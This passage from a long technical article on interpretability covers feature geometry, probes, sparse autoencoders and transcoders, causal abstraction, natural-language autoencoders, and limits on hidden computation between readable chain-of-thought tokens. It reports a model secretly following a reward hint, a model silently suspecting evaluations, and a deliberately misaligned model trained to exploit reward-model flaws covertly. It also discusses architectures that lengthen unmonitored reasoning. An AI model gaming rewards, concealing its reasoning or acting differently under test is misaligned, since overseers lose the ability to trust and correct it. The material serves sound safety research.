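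Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models have seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Part of the stepwise pattern came from day names among the possible next words, but a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those names. The low sensitivity around each day also resembles what Hänni's group would expect from a network that corrects small errors in its stored features, though other explanations are possible.

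### Character counts on a curve

Predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width is a harder counting problem. A model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, how long lines usually are in the text, and whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, even though its input consists only of tokens of varying length.

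They found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts close together and distant ones apart. On a straight line, 40 and 41 would be hard to tell apart unless the line were very long. Using a separate direction for every count would take up many dimensions and wouldn't mark 40 and 41 as neighbours.

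Sparse dictionary features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, with each feature active for a range of character counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, so that comparing the count with the line width gives an estimate of how much room is left on the line. The researchers checked this account by intervening on the activations. Someone who saw only the dictionary might report a few dozen separate features, such as "about 40 characters", and miss that they all represent one quantity.

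Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 410M. Model size alone did not determine how well a model handled line breaks. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the remaining differences to architecture and training data, but they do not cleanly separate the effects of the two.

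### Sequences in layers of an onion

Circles and curves still occupy fixed subspaces, which a researcher can find with linear methods. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) found features that do not occupy fixed subspaces. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and update a single state vector, to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. They expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace of the state.

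The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, instead stored the tokens at different magnitudes. A simplified version needs only one number. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and give each later token a third of the weight of the one before. The sequence A, B, A becomes

1 − 1/3 + 1/9 = 7/9.

The number is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3 gives −2/3, so the second is B. Adding 1 and multiplying by 3 gives 1, so the third is A. Csordás and colleagues compare this to an onion, because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next.

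A linear probe can't decode the third token from this number because, when the eight possible sequences are sorted by their totals, the third token alternates between A and B, so no single threshold separates them. The researchers tested the idea in real networks by intervening on the stored tokens and checking whether the output changed as predicted. At 48 and 64 dimensions, the onion was the only solution they found. Networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 dimensions learned a linear subspace for each position, although these networks were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms.

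### What favours each geometry?

In these experiments, width has the clearest effect. The evidence includes the GRU results and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which varied the width of Elhage's toy model with all features equally important. If the model represents no more features than it has dimensions, none need to overlap. Otherwise, it either overlaps some features and drops others, or keeps them all and overlaps them.

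Whether features share dimensions also depends on the activation function. In the toy models, ReLU makes superposition worthwhile because it sets negative overlaps to zero, so they add no error. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and others with a quadratic activation, in which features share dimensions only if they take extreme values more often than a normal distribution would produce. In some cases where ReLU produces small separate groups of features, the quadratic version produces one large block of overlapping features. Most current language models use smoother relatives of ReLU in much larger networks, and nobody has shown which of these patterns, if either, they follow.

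Whether features form circles may depend more on the data than on the architecture. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and others in which toy models formed clusters and circles when features were correlated and the network had either few dimensions or a penalty on large weights. That would explain why GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays that it cannot use for arithmetic.

The role of recurrence is the hardest to judge. A recurrent network can decode an onion code by applying the same update repeatedly, while a feedforward network would need more layers for each token. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that non-linear codes are inefficient for neural networks for roughly this reason. But the wide GRUs, which were also recurrent, learned linear subspaces, so recurrence may make onion codes possible but favour them only when the state is also small. It is not known whether the recurrent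 layers of large language models store anything in this way.

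## Which features can a probe or a sparse autoencoder recover?

A linear probe is a single-layer learner, so it has the same limits as a perceptron. If a layer stores two yes-or-no features along separate directions, a linear probe can read each of them but not their XOR, unless the network has also computed a feature such as whether both are true.

In 2023, this limit made one network's linear representation look non-linear. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello and looked for the state of the board in its activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did poorly and probes with a hidden layer did well, which suggested that the network stored the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to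 move, and linear probes worked. With the original labels, a linear probe would have had to compute an XOR, because a disc is black when exactly one of the statements "this disc is mine" and "it is white's turn" is true.

A probe with a hidden layer can itself compute the XOR of two stored features, a and b. Two hidden units are enough, as in the parity tree, because the XOR equals ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1). The probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the network ever combined a and b. Even a linear probe may find an XOR that training never produced, because a wide layer with random weights makes every AND readable, as Hänni's group proved.

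### Information that a probe can use

It is tempting to say that a deeper layer contains more information about wheels than the pixels do. In the standard sense, due to Claude Shannon, it can't. Shannon's mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about a property y disappear when an ideal reader, with unlimited computing power, sees the activations h. A layer computes its output from its input alone, so an ideal reader of the input could do the same computation. It follows that

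I(output of the layer; y) ≤ I(input of the layer; y).

Each layer can preserve information about wheels or lose it, but never add any.

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues defined a quantity that can increase from layer to layer. They fix a family of probes in advance and measure

usable information = (lowest loss without h) − (lowest loss with h),

where both losses are the best that any probe in the family can achieve. The loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer.

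If y is the XOR of two random bits, x₁ and x₂, an ideal reader who sees the bits gains one bit of information about y. A linear probe gains none, because its best prediction is 50:50 in all four cases. If a layer keeps both bits and also computes A, their AND, then y equals x₁ + x₂ − 2A, and a linear probe gains one bit as well. The Shannon information about y stays at one bit, while the information usable by a linear probe rises from zero to one bit.

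The difference between a probe's accuracy on a layer and its accuracy on the raw input shrinks as the probe becomes more powerful. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Such a probe would do as well on the raw input as on any layer, so we could learn nothing from its score about what the network computes.

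### How many labels can a linear probe fit?

Linear probes can fail in the opposite direction too, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they can fit labels that have no pattern at all. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling N points "yes" or "no" a linear rule can reproduce. If the rule has p fitted numbers (the weights plus a constant) and the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line, the count is

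C(N, p) = 2 × [the number of ways to choose at most p − 1 items from N − 1].

The proof adds the points one at a time. If a plane can produce a labelling of the first N points, that labelling extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when a plane that produces it can pass through the new point. Requiring the plane to pass through that point leaves one fewer number to fit, so C(N, p − 1) labellings extend in both ways. Therefore C(N + 1, p) = C(N, p) + C(N, p − 1), and the formula follows.

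For the four corners of a square, p is 3 and the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except XOR and its opposite. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, p is 4,097, so a linear probe can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples. It can fit about 98.5% of the labellings of 8,000 examples, exactly half for 8,194, and about 1% for 8,400.

A probe's perfect score on a few thousand training examples is no evidence that a feature is present. With 4,000 photographs, a linear probe could fit an XOR that the layer has not computed by exploiting irrelevant differences between the pictures. It would then do no better than chance on new ones. Testing on new examples exposes this failure, unless they share something with the training examples that the probe could memorise.

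### Control tasks

Text has this problem because the same words recur. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

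| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so the probe used most of the extra capacity to memorise words. Cutting the layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

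The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may come partly from how easily a probe can recognise individual words there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task measures only the probe. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task with random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it was the least selective method tested, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A random tag depends on the word, which the activations presumably encode, so some of the accuracy on the control task may come from the network rather than the probe.

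Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to whatever a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. Activations from early positions work more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes have a higher chance of ranking a success above a failure than the probes with shuffled labels, by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

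### The encoder of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels, but its encoder, f = ReLU(Wh + b), is still a single layer. Given a dictionary, one could instead run a many-step search for the best sparse code for each activation vector, meaning the code that reconstructs the vector well with the fewest active entries. The encoder replaces this search with one fixed formula for all inputs, which researchers call amortisation. The amortisation gap is how much worse the formula's codes are than the ones the search finds.

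The triangle of three features in a plane is enough to produce such a gap. The directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to zero. If at most two features are active, each at strength one, a search can recover the code exactly. Entry 1 of a one-layer encoder would have to read 1 in three of these cases: when feature 1 is active alone, when it is active with feature 2, and when it is active with feature 3. But

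(w₁ + w₂) + (w₁ + w₃) = w₁ + 0,

so, before ReLU, the readings for the two pairs must add up to the same total as the readings for feature 1 alone and for the empty input. If the first three readings are all 1, the reading for the empty input is also 1, and the entry reports a feature that isn't there. No choice of weights avoids this. An encoder with a threshold can still tell which features are active, as the earlier table showed, but it gets their strengths wrong.

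Charles O'Neill, Alim Gumran and David Klindt proved in 2024 that a one-layer encoder can't always produce the best sparse code, even where that code is recoverable in principle. More elaborate encoders did better in their experiments. Like a deeper probe, a deeper encoder could compute features of its own, but it has less freedom than the probe because each entry in its code must still help to rebuild h through a single direction.

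Barez and colleagues list other faults that have less to do with the encoder: dictionary entries that never activate, duplicate entries, concepts that split across several entries, and dictionaries that differ when training starts from different random weights.

### Features spread over layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the network computed them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains why this makes circuits hard to trace. An interpretable feature is typically a combination of a very large number of MLP units, each with its own non-linearity. To trace how a wheel feature contributes to a car feature, a researcher has to account for all of those units, and the result can differ between inputs.

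A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of reconstructing its activations. It takes the MLP's input x and computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), then ŷ = Df + c. Training keeps f sparse and ŷ close to the MLP's output. Each entry of f reads from the residual stream along one direction (its row of W) and writes to it along another (its column of D). Ignoring attention and the rescaling between layers, the direct effect of entry i on entry j of a later layer's transcoder is i's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of i's write direction and j's read direction.

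If a network builds up the same wheel feature over layers 5 to 9, separate transcoders would represent it as a chain of five entries. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a single entry at layer 5 could represent the whole chain. A cross-layer transcoder therefore gives shorter diagrams, but it needs many more weights, since an entry in the first of 32 layers needs 32 output directions.

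A replacement that gives the right outputs may still compute them differently from the original. The tree and the counting network for parity agreed on every input but shared few intermediate features, and a transcoder could differ from its MLP in the same way. A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps, because an entry at layer 5 can write a result directly into layer 9 even if the model computes that result in several steps. Interventions on the original model can test whether it performs the steps shown in the diagram.

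### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If a tool finds features that training produced, it should find far fewer of them in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and untrained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, which is 262,144 entries per layer for the largest model, with 32 active at a time.

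Heap and colleagues sampled 100 entries from each dictionary and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, explain each entry from the texts that activated it. The same model then used the explanation to judge whether words highlighted in other texts had activated the entry. They repeated this for models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and for the Pythia models before training. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's vector.

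The explanations for the noise control scored close to chance. Those for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones in many settings, especially in the larger models, but scored lower in the smallest models. Reconstruction quality was also often similar between random and trained networks. The scores also did not reflect some differences between dictionaries for the same model. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia, explanations for much smaller dictionaries scored similarly, even though those dictionaries reconstructed the activations badly.

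A sparse autoencoder can find easily explained entries even in an untrained network, because random weights preserve sparse structure in the text. If the input vectors are sums of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying them by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which is the same sparse code with different directions. For example, in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one entry at layer 12 responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis lessons, simulators or running shoes. That entry is easy to explain, but it shows only that the network distinguishes different words.

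Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers contain more abstract features. In random networks, most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Their result concerns average explanation scores, which are weak evidence of whether an entry is something the model learned. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

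### Matching any network with any algorithm

Researchers often see interventions as the remedy for these problems. One demanding version, causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should end with "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person. To test whether a language model does this, a researcher looks for an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should encode whether the giver was named first or second. She replaces those coordinates with the values from a sentence in which the first-named person is the giver, maps everything back and lets the model continue. The intervention succeeds if the answer switches to "Kristi".

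Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the alignment map can be any reversible function, because for any algorithm that solves the task, some such map aligns the network with it perfectly. Their theorem assumes that one could list all possible inputs, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, and that every answer is reachable from every layer. The network must also solve the task and have enough room for the algorithm's steps.

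An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each activation vector identifies its input, so the map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm and write those values into its output coordinates. After the researcher swaps some of these values, the reverse map can choose activations that make the remaining layers give the required answer, which means the map itself has carried out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data.

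Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that such maps can be learned in practice. On a task that asks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, a flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy with a small network with random weights. On the sentence task, flexible maps reached 100% with randomly initialised Pythia models. The maps also aligned the algorithm well with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples not used to train the maps, so a held-out test alone would not have revealed the problem.

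By contrast, a linear map came close to perfect alignment with the largest model tested (410 million parameters) only when training was complete, and the map's accuracy rose with the model's ability. In this case, restricting the map to linear functions was enough to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds some support for the restriction, since nobody at the time knew of a variable in a pretrained large language model that affected the output and had a non-linear representation. But a linear map would miss the onion-like codes found in small recurrent networks, and researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to discover any non-linear representations in large models.

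Interventions that use an alignment map are still informative if the map is simple and the same procedure fails on a random network. The evidence is stronger if the map also predicts effects it was never trained to produce. Without such restrictions, an alignment map has the same problem as a deep probe.

### Putting activations into words

The newest tools describe activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h and writes a description of up to a few hundred words, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from that description alone. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to the activation, since otherwise the verbaliser produces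 nonsense. They then trained the pair together to reduce the reconstruction error. The descriptions account for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% at the end of training.

The verbaliser is a whole language model, far more powerful than any of the probes above, and it can write things that the activation doesn't contain. Its texts often contain false claims about the input. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the passage never mentioned. Its claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. To check for hidden codes between the two models, the researchers paraphrased the texts or translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse.

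The researchers tested some descriptions by intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but told that even numbers earn a reward, it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the verbaliser's text to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. This made odd answers more common, and had a larger effect than a random change of direction. The edit never named an odd number, so the text seems to have captured something the answer depended on. In a similar test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

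Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled explanations mentioned this suspicion. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, and adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that none of this shows a belief, because a feature for artificial-sounding prompts, or for the format of benchmark questions, would respond to the same changes in the same way.

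In another test, AI investigators had to find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. It had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, then trained further to exploit those flaws secretly. Natural language autoencoders let the investigators trace the behaviour to this knowledge without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained traces of the invented study. This may not matter to an investigator who only wants to uncover the secret, but it makes the secret's appearance in the text weaker evidence that the particular activation encoded it. The choice of layer also mattered. A version trained on activations from two thirds of the way through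 the model mentioned individual flaws but never reward models as such.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) adds further tests, such as whether the texts reveal that a hint misled the model or that the model made something up without saying so. Giving the verbaliser activations from several layers and positions was one of the changes that improved the results, and the paper's extensions also reduced false claims. All the scores rose early in training, but long training lowered them on some of the auditing tests, so better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful descriptions.

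*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a more restricted method, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how fast the model's later outputs change as each activation changes. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages such effects over many contexts to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures causal effects directly, and it is much less likely than a verbaliser to produce a made-up explanation. But averaging can hide features whose effect depends on context. If an activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, as an input to an XOR might, the average effect is close to zero.

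Gurnee and Sofroniew's group claims that the model can report these representations, maintain them on request and use them in reasoning steps it doesn't write out, much as people can with conscious thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the unpublished report was still changing while they wrote their commentary, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the method but too small to test the broader claims about Claude.

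## How much computation fits between two readable steps?

A language model that reasons in writing leaves a record that anyone can read without a probe. The computation between one token and the next stays in the model's activations, so a plan that can be computed between two tokens doesn't have to appear in the text. The architecture limits how long this hidden computation can be, and researchers usually describe the limit in terms of circuit complexity.

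### Circuits of fixed depth

A circuit is a network of gates that each compute something simple, such as the AND of their inputs. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would be the running time, because gates on the same level can run simultaneously but a gate can't run until those that feed into it have finished.

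Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one, and someone swaps two cups at a time. Following the ball one swap at a time takes n steps for n swaps. A shallower circuit combines neighboring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then combines those in pairs, until one rearrangement remains. That takes log₂ n rounds, or ten rounds for 1,024 swaps.

AC⁰ and TC⁰ are classes of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth as the input grows. The number of gates can grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input length. AC⁰ circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ circuits also have threshold gates, which activate when more than a certain number of their inputs are active, much like perceptrons with equal weights. TC⁰ circuits can compute parity by counting the active bits in one layer, as the counting network for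 eight bits did, but AC⁰ circuits provably can't compute it. Neither kind of circuit can solve the five-cups problem, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

In May 2026, Svete, Merrill and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that padded transformers with a fixed number of layers exactly match AC⁰ if they store each number with a fixed number of bits, and TC⁰ if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. Padding adds filler symbols after the input, which give the model more positions to work in. Without it, the number of pairs of positions that attention compares is only the square of the input length. This limits the parallel work, so most earlier results showed only that circuits can imitate transformers, not the converse.

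On an input of length N, each position needs about log N bits to distinguish it from the others. Beyond that, neither more precision nor wider vectors change the class of problems the model can solve, but extra depth does. If the model runs a block of layers about log N times, it matches circuits whose depth also grows as log N, which is enough to solve the cups problem.

All this concerns how families of models behave as inputs get longer, so we can't use it to work out how many swaps a particular 60-layer model can follow.

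### Doubling the reach

Many problems that look sequential need surprisingly few layers. For example, the string "baebcabebdea" ends in a, and an induction head would continue it with b, because b followed the previous a. In the two-step version of the task, the model repeats the lookup from the b it found in the string. The b before that one was followed by c, so the answer is c.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Hsu, Sanford and Telgarsky) shows that a transformer with one head per layer can do k such lookups in at most 2 + log₂ k layers, so sixteen lookups take at most six layers and 1,024 take at most twelve. The first two layers act as an induction head and leave each position with a pointer to the place one lookup away. In the third layer, every position attends to that place and copies the pointer stored there, which leads two lookups away. The fourth layer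 repeats this step and gives each position a pointer to the place four lookups away. Training by gradient descent appears to produce the same solution.

On the way to eight lookups, the last position holds the results of one, two and four lookups but never of three, so it doesn't show every step in order. The third result is at the position one lookup away, which holds the result of looking two places further.

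Logarithmic depth is probably the best possible for transformers of moderate width. This assumes that no fast parallel algorithm can tell one large ring of points from two rings half its size. Recurrent models that read the string once, such as Mamba, need far more layers, at least k, unless their state grows nearly in proportion to the length of the string (for a fixed k). A single attention layer that writes intermediate tokens needs at least k of them unless the layer is very large.

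### What writing changes

Writing down intermediate results lets the model reuse its layers. If it writes the order of the cups after each swap, each forward pass only has to apply one swap to the latest order, and the total depth of the computation grows with the number of tokens.

A transformer can send a result back to its lower layers only by putting it into a token. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that later positions can read information from earlier ones through attention, but a result that layer 40 computes is available only to layers 41 and above, however many tokens follow. In Google's Gemma 3 models, which have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, each token carries at most 18 bits, while the 1,152 numbers in the smallest model's residual stream take up 18,432 bits at 16 bits each.

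So a computation with enough dependent steps has to pass through the text. This is one of the main reasons to think that reading a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) can reveal what the model is doing. The argument holds even if the text is dishonest or unclear, but it doesn't establish how many steps are enough.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat everything a model does while answering as one circuit, in which the output of each forward pass feeds the next, and mark the points whose contents a person can read, such as tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit excludes lookup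 tables, which need little depth but exponentially many gates.

Each operation may combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because (a + b) and (c + d) can be computed together. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

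- first hidden layer: multiply by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1), total 2
- second hidden layer: multiply (1), add four products (2), apply ReLU (1), total 4
- output: multiply (1), add four products (2), total 3

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Width has little effect on this bound, which would be only 25 with 1,024 units in each hidden layer.

For the Gemma 3 models, at the longest input each one accepts, the same method gives these bounds:

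| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Each layer accounts for roughly 170 to 190 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations to the largest model's total, because only ten of its layers attend to the whole text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under standard conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a sequence of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. A network of limited depth could therefore probably do only limited planning within one forward pass, although the conjectures don't establish whether a depth of 11,662 counts as low.

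### Do experts make a model shallower?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Brown-Cohen's group ran an automatic serial-depth calculator on one such design with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. It returned 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. The group concluded that mixture-of-experts models likely have lower serial depth than ordinary ones.

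But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers, and Gemma had 48. With 28 layers at the same depth per layer, Gemma's figure would be about 6,570, so the number of layers accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. The researchers also ran the expert model on 512 tokens and Gemma on 128,000, but by the hand formula this difference accounts for only about 200 operations. Gemma's four normalisation steps per layer, which rescale the vectors, add 18 operations each in that formula, and a simpler design might avoid some of them.

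Choosing experts adds a step to the layer and doesn't shorten the rest of it. Experts may still lead to shallower models, because they let designers add parameters without adding layers. Measuring that effect would require comparing models tuned for the same budget.

### A rule of thumb

In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more specific version of the measure. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and the circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

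layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, that the MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream, and that each attention head has around 128 dimensions.

A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds 240 to the depth, doubling the text length adds 60, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

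Redwood bounds the depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, compared with 4,490 on Brown-Cohen's scale, mainly because Redwood lets a single gate multiply two activations by their weights, add them and apply ReLU. Redwood also calculates normalisation factors in parallel with other work. Because the numbers depend on the method, Redwood recommends reporting the depth of a secret architecture as a multiple of a public one's, using the same method for both.

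No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Redwood estimates that depth in open models has grown with about the fourth root of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep dividing it between parameters and data as they have, depth would double only every three to four years.

### Loops and latent reasoning

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Running the whole 60-layer example four times gives 4 × 5,160 = 20,640. But looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper, since 30 layers run twice are as deep as 60 layers run once. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka argues that reused layers add hidden computation in the same way as ordinary extra layers.

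Developers can add computation between readable steps more easily in a looped model than in an ordinary transformer, whose depth is fixed before training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a developer can train a looped model cheaply with few loops and then run it with more, perhaps after a little further training. Huginn, a research model, can run 64 loops. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), OpenAI researchers responded to reports of looping in GPT-6 Astra by saying that the company had limited the technique's use.

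Latent reasoning removes the readable step. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final activation vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. Each hidden step adds the depth of another forward pass, so a thousand of them would bring the example's depth to 5,160,000.

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer sends back both the vector and the token. It still writes ordinary text, but the vector gives it a second path that never passes through a token. The total depth of computation in a long answer is about the same as in an ordinary model, whose computation also runs through every token it writes, but a reader of the text can see less of it. In tests with billion-parameter models, the design matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and it often wrote shorter reasoning.

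Those tests also suggest that a model may use little of the depth available to it. The researchers trained the feedback by running each text through the network two or three times, each time moving the final vectors one position to the right. After about three passes, further passes barely changed the vectors. A circuit three passes deep would then reproduce nearly everything this model computes from a given text, even though its architecture allows a hidden chain across thousands of tokens. Redwood is more worried about larger versions, and training could lead them to use the longer chain.

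A limit on loops per token may not limit the depth of computation across a whole answer either. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a model that runs ten loops per token but saves memory by storing only five sets of keys and values, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. At the next token, the first loop can then read a result from the previous token's sixth loop, build on it for five more loops, and store the outcome for the token after that. This hidden path gets longer with every token, even if the tokens themselves are meaningless.

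### When a recurrence has a shortcut

Mamba, a recurrent language model, updates a state at every token, so one might expect its depth to grow with the length of the text. It doesn't, because the update is linear in the state. A simplified version is

sₜ = aₜsₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where aₜ and bₜ depend on the layer's input but not on the state. Two updates in a row give

s₂ = a₂(a₁s₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)s₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂),

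which has the same form as one update. As with the swaps of the cups, a circuit can merge updates in pairs, then merge the results, and cover 131,072 tokens in 17 rounds. Attention needs about as many to add up its values over the same text. Redwood counts this as a moderate increase in depth, even when a developer runs the model one token at a time.

DeltaNets multiply the state by a matrix at each token. These matrices can also be combined in pairs, but each combination itself requires sums, so the depth is somewhat greater. For this reason, Redwood is somewhat concerned about Kimi-K3, a recent open model with a related design.

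An older kind of recurrent network computes something like sₜ = tanh(w·sₜ₋₁ + xₜ), where tanh is an S-shaped function. Two such updates put one tanh inside another, and no single tanh has the same effect. No known general method merges these updates into a compact form. The sawtooth made by composing tent maps is an extreme case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound for recurrent networks on the order of (L + T)·log D, for L layers, T tokens and width D. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 1.7 million for the example model's dimensions.

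The shortcut also speeds up training, because if a circuit can merge the updates, a computer can process all the positions in a training text in parallel. Nonlinear recurrence prevents this, and the resulting slowdown has probably done more than any safety concern to keep hidden depth low in large models.

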